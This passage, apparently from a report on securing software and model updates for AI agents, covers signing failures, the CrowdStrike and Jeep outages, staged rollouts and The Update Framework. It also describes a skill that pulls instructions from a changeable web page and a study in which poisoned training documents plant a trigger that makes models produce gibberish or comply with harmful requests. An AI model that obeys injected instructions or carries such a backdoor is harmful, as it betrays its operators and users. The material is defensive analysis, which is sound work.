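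Signing the skill would not have helped, and neither would the commonly advised step of pinning it to the exact version someone had reviewed, because the skill file never changed. The reviewer would also have to record a hash of the linked page to catch a change there, and the agent would have to refuse the page if its hash no longer matched. A simpler rule is to copy everything the agent needs into the skill and forbid the agent to take instructions from anywhere else. That rule would barely restrict a skill like this one, but it would rule out Moltbook altogether.

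Both press accounts also recommend that companies route all new skills through one source that they control. This would probably have stopped brand-landingpage if somebody had checked where the link led, but the company would then have another central source to protect, as it does when it runs its own update server.

### Poisoned training data

Training data shapes a model's new weights long before the developer deploys them. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor without breaking into anything, by writing pages that the developer will collect.

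Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They gave each model an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They repeated each setting three times and also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, for a total of 72 models.

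The aim was a model that writes normally until it sees the trigger and then produces gibberish. With 250 documents the attack worked at every size. With 100 it did not work reliably. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training text was

smallest model: 420,000 / (20 × 600 million) = 0.0035%

largest model: 420,000 / (20 × 13 billion) = 0.00016%

If the poisoned share of the training data had determined success, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, and the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share.

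Because of this study, developers can no longer count on attacks of this kind becoming harder as models grow, but it does not show that somebody could take over a leading model with 250 web pages. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than paying a particular forged invoice. An attacker also has to get the pages past the developer's filters and into the training set. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and commercial models get a lot of further training.

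Poisoning can compromise an update without anyone misusing the update channel. If the developer of the wholesaler's model unknowingly trains the next version on poisoned pages, it will test, approve and release that version as usual. Tests will miss the backdoor unless they include the trigger, as they missed the poisoned fish recipes in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Going back to the previous version helps only if that version was not trained on the same pages.

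An attacker with access to a developer's files could alter the data or the weights directly, without going through the web. 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that intruders at Fireworks had reached the unfinished model weights of a few customers. They stole data, but there is no sign that they changed any weights.

### How the attacks compare

| Case | Entry point | Reach | Time until someone noticed | What it took to undo |
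|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | An administrator's password | Over 12,500 machines in Ukraine on the first day, then 64 other countries | About ten weeks for the backdoor; NotPetya at once | Rebuilding machines; data without a backup was lost |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The server that built the program | Up to 18,000 customers, about 110 of them exploited | Over eight months | A clean version, and a search for what the attackers had done since |
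| Viasat, 2022 | A badly configured VPN device | Tens of thousands of modems | At once | A factory reset or a new modem |
| Stryker, 2026 | Administrators' accounts | Tens of thousands of devices | At once | About a month of recovery; some personal data was lost |
| Cursor, 2026 | A key held by a supplier | At most 5,000 users | About 11 hours | A removal program and new credentials |
| AIR's test, 2026 | A skill accepted into a public collection | About 26,000 agents, by AIR's count | Scanners never flagged it | Nothing, since the script was harmless |
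| Poisoning study, 2025 | Documents in the training data | Anyone who uses the model | Tests without the trigger would miss it | Further training, or an older model without the poisoned data |

The attackers either altered the program before its maker signed it or used a route on which the receiver checked only where the change came from, so none of them had to break cryptography. Strong signatures protected part of Cursor's business, but the attacker bypassed them through the cache.

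People noticed attacks at once only when the attacks broke things. SolarWinds stayed hidden because Orion kept working and the attackers exploited few of their victims. An attack on a company's agents could take longer to notice than a destructive attack but less time than SolarWinds. If a thief redirected only the payments to a few of the wholesaler's suppliers, those suppliers might not complain until their invoices were overdue, perhaps a month later, and by then the agents would have sent the thief a month of payments.

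Quick detection did little to limit the harm at Viasat or Stryker, where the attackers did their damage within hours of the first command. Fast delivery helped only the attackers in both cases. Cursor's users were better off because the marketplace sent the tampered extension only to people who requested it that day. If it had pushed the extension to every user, the extension would have reached far more of them in the same 11 hours.

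Sending a repair through the same channel often fails. SolarWinds produced a clean version of Orion within days, but the US government had already ordered its agencies to disconnect the program. Viasat's modems could no longer receive anything, so the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Cursor shut its marketplace while rebuilding it, and users had to download the removal program and run it themselves. The wholesaler would also need another way to reach its 300 clerks, and they would need a way to check that the message was genuine.

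## How does the signing of updates fail?

Unlike the attackers at SolarWinds and Cursor, the makers of Flame broke cryptography to get their malware installed. Flame was spyware that infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. After exposing it in May 2012, researchers found that it could pose as a Windows update, with a signature that traced back to Microsoft.

### A forged certificate

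A receiver often uses certificates to check an update. A certificate is a signed statement of who owns a public key, what the owner may use it for and when the statement expires. The receiver permanently stores a few root certificates. A root's key signs intermediate certificates, whose keys sign the certificates for the keys that sign updates. The receiver accepts a signature only if it can follow this chain back to a root.

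Microsoft ran a service that automatically issued certificates to business customers as proof that they had paid for certain licences. These certificates led back to a Microsoft root, and older versions of Windows also accepted programs signed with them. According to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), the Flame attackers' certificate would not by default have worked on Windows Vista or later, so they used a hash collision to forge one that would.

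A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Since a signer signs only the hash, a signature on one file is also valid for the other:

if *H*(harmless) = *H*(harmful), then Sign(*private key*, *H*(harmless)) is a valid signature on both

The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attackers drafted two certificates, an ordinary one that Microsoft's service would issue and another that could sign programs for any version of Windows.
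2. They added carefully calculated filler to both until the hashes matched. To do this, they had to predict details that the service would fill in, such as the serial number.
3. They requested the ordinary certificate, and the service signed it.
4. They copied the signature onto the other certificate.

Making two files with the same hash is much easier than making one that matches the hash of a file somebody else wrote. In a group of 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, but you would have to meet 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. For a sound hash function with an output of *n* bits, matching a given file takes about 2ⁿ attempts, while finding any two files that match takes about 2^(*n*/2). The service used MD5, which has a 128-bit output, so finding a collision would have taken about 2⁶⁴ attempts even without flaws in the function. MD5 had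 serious flaws, and in 2008 researchers used a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to obtain a rogue certificate.

Microsoft responded by barring certificate authorities from signing with MD5 from January 2009, but it overlooked its own licensing service. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out (Cryptography Engineering blog, 2012) that at least one of the licensing certificates from 2009 still used MD5. The attackers seem to have carried out the collision in February 2010. *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* quotes Marc Stevens, one of the researchers behind the 2008 attack, who found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant.

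To fake a Windows update, the attacker needed the forged certificate and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, also had to get between the computer and Microsoft's servers and answer in Microsoft's place. Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates in an emergency update, and planned to strengthen Windows Update further once most customers had installed that update. It could deliver the repair through Windows Update because genuine updates still reached most computers.

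### A genuine key in the wrong hands

Forging a signature took rare skill. Using somebody else's genuine key is easier, and the receiver cannot tell the difference.

Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers, delivered malware between June and November 2018. Axios' *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* (2019) reports that the malware was signed with ASUS's own certificates. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack, found the files on ASUS's official domain. Security Affairs adds that the attackers had altered a genuine program from 2015. It isn't publicly known whether they copied ASUS's private key or only got its systems to sign files for them. If they copied the key, they could go on signing files even after ASUS cleaned its servers.

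CERT-EU (2019), the European Union institutions' computer emergency team, estimated that the attack on ASUS Live Update could have affected about 500,000 computers. The malware picked its targets by checking each computer's network adapter number against a built-in list, and investigators had identified only about 660 targets, or 0.13% of the estimated total. Most owners had nothing to notice, which probably helped the attack last for months. Schneier on Security's *More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* (2019) reports that the same operation targeted six other companies, and that Kaspersky found similar malware signed by three other Asian firms. ASUS released a new version of Live Update, which, according to CERT-EU, added several checks against tampered updates.

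A stolen key is worse when nobody can replace it. In 2023 a ransomware gang published files stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The security company Binarly found in the files private keys for signing the firmware (the low-level software that starts a computer) of 57 products. It also found keys for Intel Boot Guard, used on 116 products. Boot Guard checks the firmware before the processor runs it, and the computer's maker permanently burns a hash of the public key into the hardware at the factory. This stops an attacker from substituting another key, but it also stopped MSI from replacing the stolen keys on computers it had already sold. An attacker still needs a way to write firmware to the machine, so MSI could reduce the danger by telling customers to download firmware only from its website.

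### Expiry dates

Certificates expire partly to limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. But expiration can disable a whole fleet of agents without any attacker, because every agent checks the same expiration date.

Firefox accepts only add-ons that Mozilla, its maker, has signed. Shortly after midnight UTC on 4 May 2019, an intermediate certificate that those signatures depended on expired, and Firefox began disabling add-ons that had worked for years. Tor Browser, an anonymity tool built on Firefox, lost NoScript, which blocks potentially dangerous web scripts. Mozilla's review found that the team responsible knew the expiry date but wrongly believed that Firefox ignored it.

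Firefox rechecked its add-ons every 24 hours, so the failure spread gradually. Mozilla sent out a first fix in under twelve hours. If the checks were evenly spread, up to half of the running browsers would have lost their add-ons by then. Mozilla kept the root key offline in a secure place, which was good security but added to the delay, because an engineer had to drive there to issue a new intermediate certificate. The new certificate had the same name and public key as the old one, so all the add-ons' existing signatures worked again. The quickest way to deliver the certificate was a system for running experiments in users' browsers, and people who had turned that system off for privacy had to wait or turn it on.

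In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, devices for sending video or music from a phone to a television or speaker, stopped working for many owners. A ten-year-old certificate that identified the devices had expired, so phones rejected them as untrusted. Google took several days to fix the fault and had to warn owners not to reset their devices, because phones could not set them up again after a reset. Software updates could still reach devices that owners had not reset. If updates had also relied on that certificate, Google might have had no way to repair the devices remotely.

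Microsoft handled a much larger expiry differently. Secure Boot, which lets a PC start only software signed by someone it recognises, depended for 15 years on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. These expired in June and October 2026. According to Microsoft's guidance, a PC that has only the old certificates still starts and gets ordinary Windows updates, but it cannot receive new protections for the start-up process, such as additions to the list of banned start-up programs. Such a PC fails open, so its owner may never notice that its protection is out of date, whereas Firefox failed closed and people noticed within hours.

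Microsoft also needed PC makers' cooperation to replace the 2011 certificates. A PC stores a list of certificates that may approve start-up software, along with two keys. The first can authorise changes to the list. The second, called the platform key, usually belongs to the PC maker and can authorise replacing the first. Microsoft could use its old key to add new certificates to the list, but to replace that key it needed an approval signed by the maker of each PC. A PC whose maker has gone out of business may never get that approval.

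### Replacing a key on a device that knows only the old one

Makers of other devices use a similar handover:

1. The maker creates a new pair of keys while the old private key is still safe.
2. It uses the old key to sign an update that contains the new public key.
3. Devices install this update and then accept both keys.
4. When nearly all devices have the new key, the maker sends an update that removes the old one.

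Suppose the wholesaler's agent program goes through this handover while 12 of the 300 laptops are switched off in a cupboard. When the clerks switch them on, the laptops have only the old key and reject every current update. The maker has to keep the update from step 2 available so that these laptops can install it first. If someone has stolen the old key in the meantime, the laptops cannot distinguish the maker's handover update from a thief's, and the wholesaler must reinstall the program by some other route.

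Makers therefore have to switch agents to a new key before the old one fails. They can plan for an expiry date, but they get no warning of a theft or of a mathematical discovery that breaks the signature scheme.

### The findings of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards several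 years from now, but will instead do so in the first half of 2027.

The NSA (2026), which is responsible for protecting classified US networks, had already told the operators of those networks on 2 December to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, but that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Britain kept its target of moving the most important systems by the end of 2030.

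NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST was apparently assessing papers Anthropic had published days earlier, not the secret findings. The companies' statement on 5 December covers the secret findings, but outsiders cannot check it.

Nobody outside the small group with access knows whether the findings affect the signatures on software updates. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves, but allowed larger curves and RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred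 those alternatives. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the makers of Chrome and Firefox are also moving away from one of the 256-bit curves, P-256. That is better evidence than the wording of the advisory, since browser makers have little reason to disrupt websites unnecessarily. But it does not show how much an attack would cost, which many developers would need to know before deciding how urgently to replace their update keys.

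A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack on the encryption becomes practical. Signatures don't carry this risk, because a forged signature works only against a device that still accepts the vulnerable scheme. A developer can therefore prevent forgeries by replacing the scheme in time. This is more reassuring for a laptop program that updates every week than for a machine that will run for 20 years.

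### Changing the signature scheme

To move to a different signature scheme, a device needs a new key and new code for checking signatures. The update that delivers both must pass the old check. If attackers can already forge signatures under the old scheme, they can send their own version of that update and make the device accept their key.

Adding a post-quantum signature does not help while the device still accepts the old kind by itself. Valsorda makes this point about systems that verify identity in general, which are secure only after the last vulnerable root has gone. A developer who wants to use two schemes during the transition has to choose a rule:

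| The device installs an update if | An attacker has to forge | Genuine updates stop if the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Either signature is valid | The weaker scheme | Loses both keys |
| Both signatures are valid | Both schemes | Loses either key |

Requiring both a classical and a post-quantum signature on each update is safer against attack than requiring only one, and it is sensible while post-quantum schemes are still new. It also gives the developer a second key that could be lost. During the transition, devices that cannot yet check post-quantum signatures will still need updates, so many developers will have to accept the classical signature alone.

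Some hardware may not allow a change at all. The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the fixed keys from which a device starts its checks) may be impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment will need replacing. Many computers keep a private key in a TPM, a security chip that can prove which machine is connecting. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and one size of RSA. He argues that a weak key in a chip may still be safer than a strong one on a disk. Extracting a key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so P-256 is not the weakest part as long as breaking it costs more than that.

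Standards for post-quantum firmware signing exist, and purchasing rules are starting to require them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for everyone else. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, under this plan, federal agencies should use post-quantum signatures by 2031 and NIST will disallow quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035. Soghoian reports that NIST has since promised a faster timetable.

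The main general-purpose post-quantum signature scheme is ML-DSA. At the strength the NSA requires, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, which is an obstacle for devices with little memory. For firmware, the NSA also accepts LMS and XMSS, two schemes whose security depends only on a hash function. Their private keys contain a fixed supply of one-time keys, and an attacker may be able to forge signatures if the developer uses one of them twice. A developer could accidentally reuse a key after restoring a signing machine from an old backup.

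The new schemes may need replacing too. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No production system was using HAWK. Hurst advises making sure that systems can change algorithms again without an outage. For a device maker, this means leaving spare memory and using a signature-checking program that updates can replace.

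### What a valid signature does not prove

Even if the mathematics is sound and the key is safe, a signature doesn't show how the developer produced the file. SolarWinds signed a program that attackers had altered during the build. Outsiders can sometimes detect such tampering by building the program again from its source code and comparing the hashes. They can't do the same for the weights of a large model, because repeating the training would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce exactly the same numbers.

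A signature also doesn't show that a change is safe, as with the wholesaler's mistyped €20 limit. An old update keeps its valid signature even after the developer discovers a flaw in it, so an attacker who controls the connection can bring the flaw back by offering a laptop last year's version. Devices can prevent this by refusing any version number lower than the highest they have installed, but then a developer who wants to undo a bad update has to release the old code under a higher number.

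Finally, a valid signature does not show that other people received the same file. A developer can sign one version of an agent for a single customer and another for everyone else, whether by choice, under an attacker's control or on a government's order, and both versions will pass the signature check. Customers could check for this by comparing hashes with one another or looking them up in a public log of releases, if the developer keeps one. The wholesaler could do that for the agent program on its laptops, but not for the hosted model.

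## How far does a faulty but genuine update spread?

A device that checks signatures correctly will still install a faulty update if its developer signed it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures reported by TechTarget, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

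### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the sensor went to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new attack techniques were not released in stages. TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, to all customers at once. Even customers who kept their sensors two versions behind got the files as soon as everyone else.

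CrowdStrike regarded the files as configuration data, not code. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting employers change Claude Code's instruction text without the user's approval. But data can crash a program that reads it wrongly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how this happened:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Its definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
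2. In the tests, and in the first four sets of rules that used the feature, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor therefore never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July a new set of rules required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks files before release approved it, because that program also assumed 21 values.
4. The sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. Nothing in its code checked whether the list was long enough, so it read memory beyond the end, and Windows crashed.

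CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it reached an average of about 109,000 of the affected computers a minute.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so most of these computers crashed again before they could download anything. Technicians had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after typing a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. Some customers got the repair by restarting as many as 15 times, until a download finished before the next crash. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

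### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Within days, CrowdStrike added the missing length check and made its build tools compare the number of fields with the number of values. It also began testing every new set of rules in the sensor's interpreter, instead of relying on its test of the first set. These repairs address this fault and closely similar ones.

Other changes limit the damage from unforeseen faults. CrowdStrike now releases the files in stages and can withdraw one before it reaches most customers. Customers can schedule updates for test machines before critical ones, or stay on a particular version. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), a sensor can also detect that its computer keeps crashing and switch to a safe mode automatically.

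Microsoft now requires makers of Windows security products to release updates gradually. It has also built Quick Machine Recovery, which it describes as a way to fix computers remotely when they fail to start. This gives a broken computer a second route for repairs, which CrowdStrike's customers lacked in 2024.

Moving security software out of the kernel took longer. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that such products can now watch for suspicious activity and block it from outside the kernel. CrowdStrike's Falcon is due to use the new platform in early 2027, but CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel protection. It argues that attackers operate in the kernel, so defenders have to operate there too. The argument has some merit, since independent experts told CIO Dive that security software outside the kernel is easier for malware to disable and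 may learn of a malicious program too late to stop it.

### The Jeep update

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update was for the module that connects the car to the mobile network, but it could disrupt communication with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, causing that processor to reset. If that happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning. One owner quoted by Jalopnik was driving at 70 mph on an interstate when the car shut off.

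FCA US, Jeep's manufacturer, listed 24,238 vehicles in its filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710*, 2025). It identified them from its records of which cars had received the update. As of 15 October, the company knew of no accidents or injuries. It had opened its safety investigation only the day before, the same day NHTSA phoned to say it had more than 200 complaints.

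Jeep's engineers cancelled the faulty Wrangler 4xe update on Friday evening, but a Jeep representative told owners that the company could not remove copies that cars had already downloaded. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025) reports that Jeep sent a fix on Saturday evening that restored the earlier version. Most of the cars could receive it because they could still be switched on and reach the mobile network. The fix was an interim repair. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), dated 23 October, told dealers to stop selling the affected vehicles and said that the company was still developing the final remedy.

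Owners had to click on a message to install the faulty update, while the fix installed automatically. Requiring their approval gave little protection, because owners can't tell from a pop-up message whether new software will interfere with the drive system.

### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout with automatic halting, the central source does the following:

1. It sends the update to a small share of the fleet, such as 1%.
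2. It waits for a set period and compares the updated agents with those on the old version.
3. If the updated agents do worse by more than a set limit, the system stops the rollout and returns them to the old version without waiting for a person to decide.
4. Otherwise it sends the update to a larger share and repeats the comparison.

The crash limit has to allow for chance. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 agents normally crash in a day. Random variation will take the count above 35 on fewer than one day in a thousand, so 35 is a reasonable limit for a first stage of 10,000 agents. An update that crashes one agent in 100 adds about 100 crashes and exceeds the limit. An update that crashes one agent in 5,000 adds two and passes, though it will crash 200 agents in a fleet of a million.

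Small fleets benefit less from a staged rollout. At the furniture wholesaler, 1% of the fleet is three laptops. If an update fails only with an old type of scanner that ten of the 300 clerks use, a random first stage has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The wholesaler would do better to pick its first laptops deliberately.

The system can halt a rollout only when something it measures goes wrong. Crashes are easy to count, but trial users rated the flattering version of GPT-4o well, so an automatic rule based on those ratings would have widened the rollout.

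The agent must also still have the old version to return to it. One common design has room for two copies of the program. The device installs the update in the spare space and starts it. If the new copy doesn't confirm within a few minutes that it is working, a small program that updates never change starts the old one. UN vehicle rules call for a similar fallback when an installation fails. A check in the first few minutes would have missed the fault in Jeep's update, because some cars lost power only after a period of driving. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its actions, such as payments it has already made.

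### One million agents

Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 agents, and any fault in an update shows up within a day. If the operator sends the update to 1% first and waits 24 hours, a fault reaches 10,000 agents instead of all of them.

Now suppose the update is an urgent correction, perhaps for agents that obey commands hidden in invoices. Staging it the same way leaves 990,000 agents uncorrected for a day:

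990,000 × 24 hours = 23.76 million agent-hours

A shorter wait costs less but catches fewer faults:

| Wait after the first 1% | Uncorrected agent-hours | A real fault that took about this long to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 million | CrowdStrike's file |
| 24 hours | 23.76 million | Jeep's update |
| 48 hours | 47.52 million | The GPT-4o update |
| 90 days | 2.14 billion | A defect in Microsoft's email service |

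Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how the two risks compare. Let *p* be the probability that the correction is itself faulty, *D* the damage a faulty correction does to each agent that gets it, and *d* the hourly damage per agent from the flaw it is meant to fix. Staging saves each of the 990,000 waiting agents an expected loss of *p* × *D* and costs each of them 24 hours of the old flaw. So it pays if

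*p* × *D* > 24 × *d*

If one correction in 100 is faulty and each faulty one does €400 of damage per agent, the left side is €4. Staging is then worthwhile unless the existing flaw costs more than about 17 cents per agent per hour. A flaw that nobody is exploiting probably costs less than that, while one that makes agents pay forged invoices could cost far more.

The formula understates the value of staging because it does not account for the size of the fleet, and the damage per agent rises with the number affected. When 8.5 million computers fail together, there are not enough technicians to fix them all at once, and an airline cannot rebook its passengers on another airline whose systems are also down.

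An operator can avoid much of the dilemma by stopping the faulty behaviour first and repairing it afterwards. Cancelling the agents' permission to make payments is a simple change that the operator can rehearse, so it can go to the whole fleet at once. The retrained model or rewritten instruction can then follow in stages. This means a day without automatic payments, which the wholesaler could tolerate but some operators could not.

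Any route that skips the stages needs strict limits on its use. CrowdStrike had good reason for a fast route, since new attacks spread quickly, but the company used it several times a day for routine work. The pressure to do the same is growing as AI finds more software flaws. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed a series of outages in November 2026 to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). His explanation is plausible but unproven. The data scientist Vasant Dhar complains in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything".

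### When the spares have the same fault

Staging is bad at catching faults that stay hidden for a long time, as one of those outages shows. On 12 November 2026 Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, failed for nearly a day and cut off 450 million users. Deutscher reports that Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect that made the servers directing traffic to the service stop responding under heavy load. That day, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The service could normally handle all three at once. A first stage of 1% would probably have run without trouble, because it would not have faced this combination.

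When some servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which is the right response if one server has broken down by itself. Here it put more load on machines with the same weakness. Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause disables several components that were supposed to back each other up.

Agents that share a model and a prompt are exposed to it too. Suppose the wholesaler has three agents check every invoice, and each misses 5% of forgeries. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss a forgery with probability

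0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%, or one forgery in 8,000

If all three are copies of one agent and always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 5%. For real copies, it falls somewhere in between, because models choose their words partly at random. But if a forger finds a layout that reliably fools one copy, it will fool the others too.

Separately written programs fail together more often than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was very reliable on its own, but in a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than independent mistakes would produce. In two of those cases, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were hard enough that different people got them wrong.

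The same seems to be true of language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, which is very different from a task like paying invoices. Still, a company that buys a second leading model to check the first is probably getting less protection than it thinks.

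A second supplier gives good protection against a faulty update. CrowdStrike's file crashed no Mac or Linux computers, and a bad release from one model developer doesn't change another developer's weights. Bad updates are therefore very unlikely to break two developers' models at the same time, even if the same forged invoice could fool both.

### Is variety worth the trouble?

The argument for variety is older than today's AI. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security experts warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Windows let a single attack spread almost everywhere. Uniformity can also do harm without an attack or outage. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each had used its own, less accurate method. By the same logic,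 if every furniture company used the same agent, a small supplier whose genuine invoices looked unusual to that agent would have trouble getting paid by anyone.

The argument against variety is that it multiplies the work. If the wholesaler uses three models and two versions of the harness, it has to test six combinations each time it changes an instruction, and it has to follow security notices from three developers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that uniform systems are easier to configure properly, and that attackers often get in through poor configuration.

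Variety also makes small emergencies more frequent. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in any year, independently of the others:

| | One model for all agents | Three models, a third of the agents each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one serious flaw | 10% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |
| Chance that flaws affect every agent | 10% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Average share of agents affected | 10% | 10% |

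Running three different models instead of one leaves the average loss the same but makes losing every agent at once less likely. That helps an operator whose main fear is a total failure, such as a hospital that needs some agents working at all times. It hurts an operator for whom a single compromised agent is a disaster, because an attacker then has three models to try. Correlated flaws would raise the 0.1% chance that all three fail together, and nobody knows by how much.

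Using three models is probably not worth the trouble for the wholesaler. It could get much of the benefit from an ordinary program that holds any payment to a new bank account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The program may have bugs, but neither a model update nor a note on an invoice can change that rule.

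## Can control be divided so that one stolen key is not enough?

A company that runs its agents on three models can still lose all of them to one thief if a single key signs the updates for all three. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent users a new key but used the old one to authenticate it, and the intruder might have had the old key. Around the same time, someone broke into a signing system at Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, and used it to sign tampered copies of a remote-login program. Red Hat kept its key in special hardware and believed that nobody had copied it, but had no secure way to tell users' computers to reject the tampered copies.

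*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) used both incidents to argue that an update system should stay safe after a thief has taken some of its keys. The paper presented The Update Framework (TUF), which was designed to do this.

### The four roles of TUF

TUF divides the power to approve updates among four roles, each with its own keys for signing short lists that describe the update files. Some keys are kept offline, on a device with no network connection, while others are kept online, on a server where a program can use them automatically.

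| Role | What it signs | Usual place of its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that belong to each role, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline, or online for convenience |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an early expiry date | Online |

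Each role can require signatures from a threshold number of its keys, such as two of three. The targets role can also let others sign for some of the files, so that a supplier's key can sign only that supplier's software.

TUF's *Security* describes several attacks that need no stolen key, because the attacker sends only genuine, signed files. In a rollback attack, for example, the attacker offers an old version to bring back an old flaw. TUF applies the usual defence, refusing lower version numbers, to every signed list, and the snapshot role extends it to all the targets lists together.

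In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending an old answer to hide new updates from the receiver. The timestamp role makes this detectable by signing a new statement at short intervals. If the last statement expires before a new one arrives, the receiver can detect that something is wrong, though it still can't get the update.

A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never current at the same time. For example, an attacker might give the furniture wholesaler's laptops a new agent program that opens web links in invoices, together with an old instruction file that has no warning about links. The snapshot role prevents this by specifying which versions belong together.

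Under the TUF specification, a laptop checks for an update like this:

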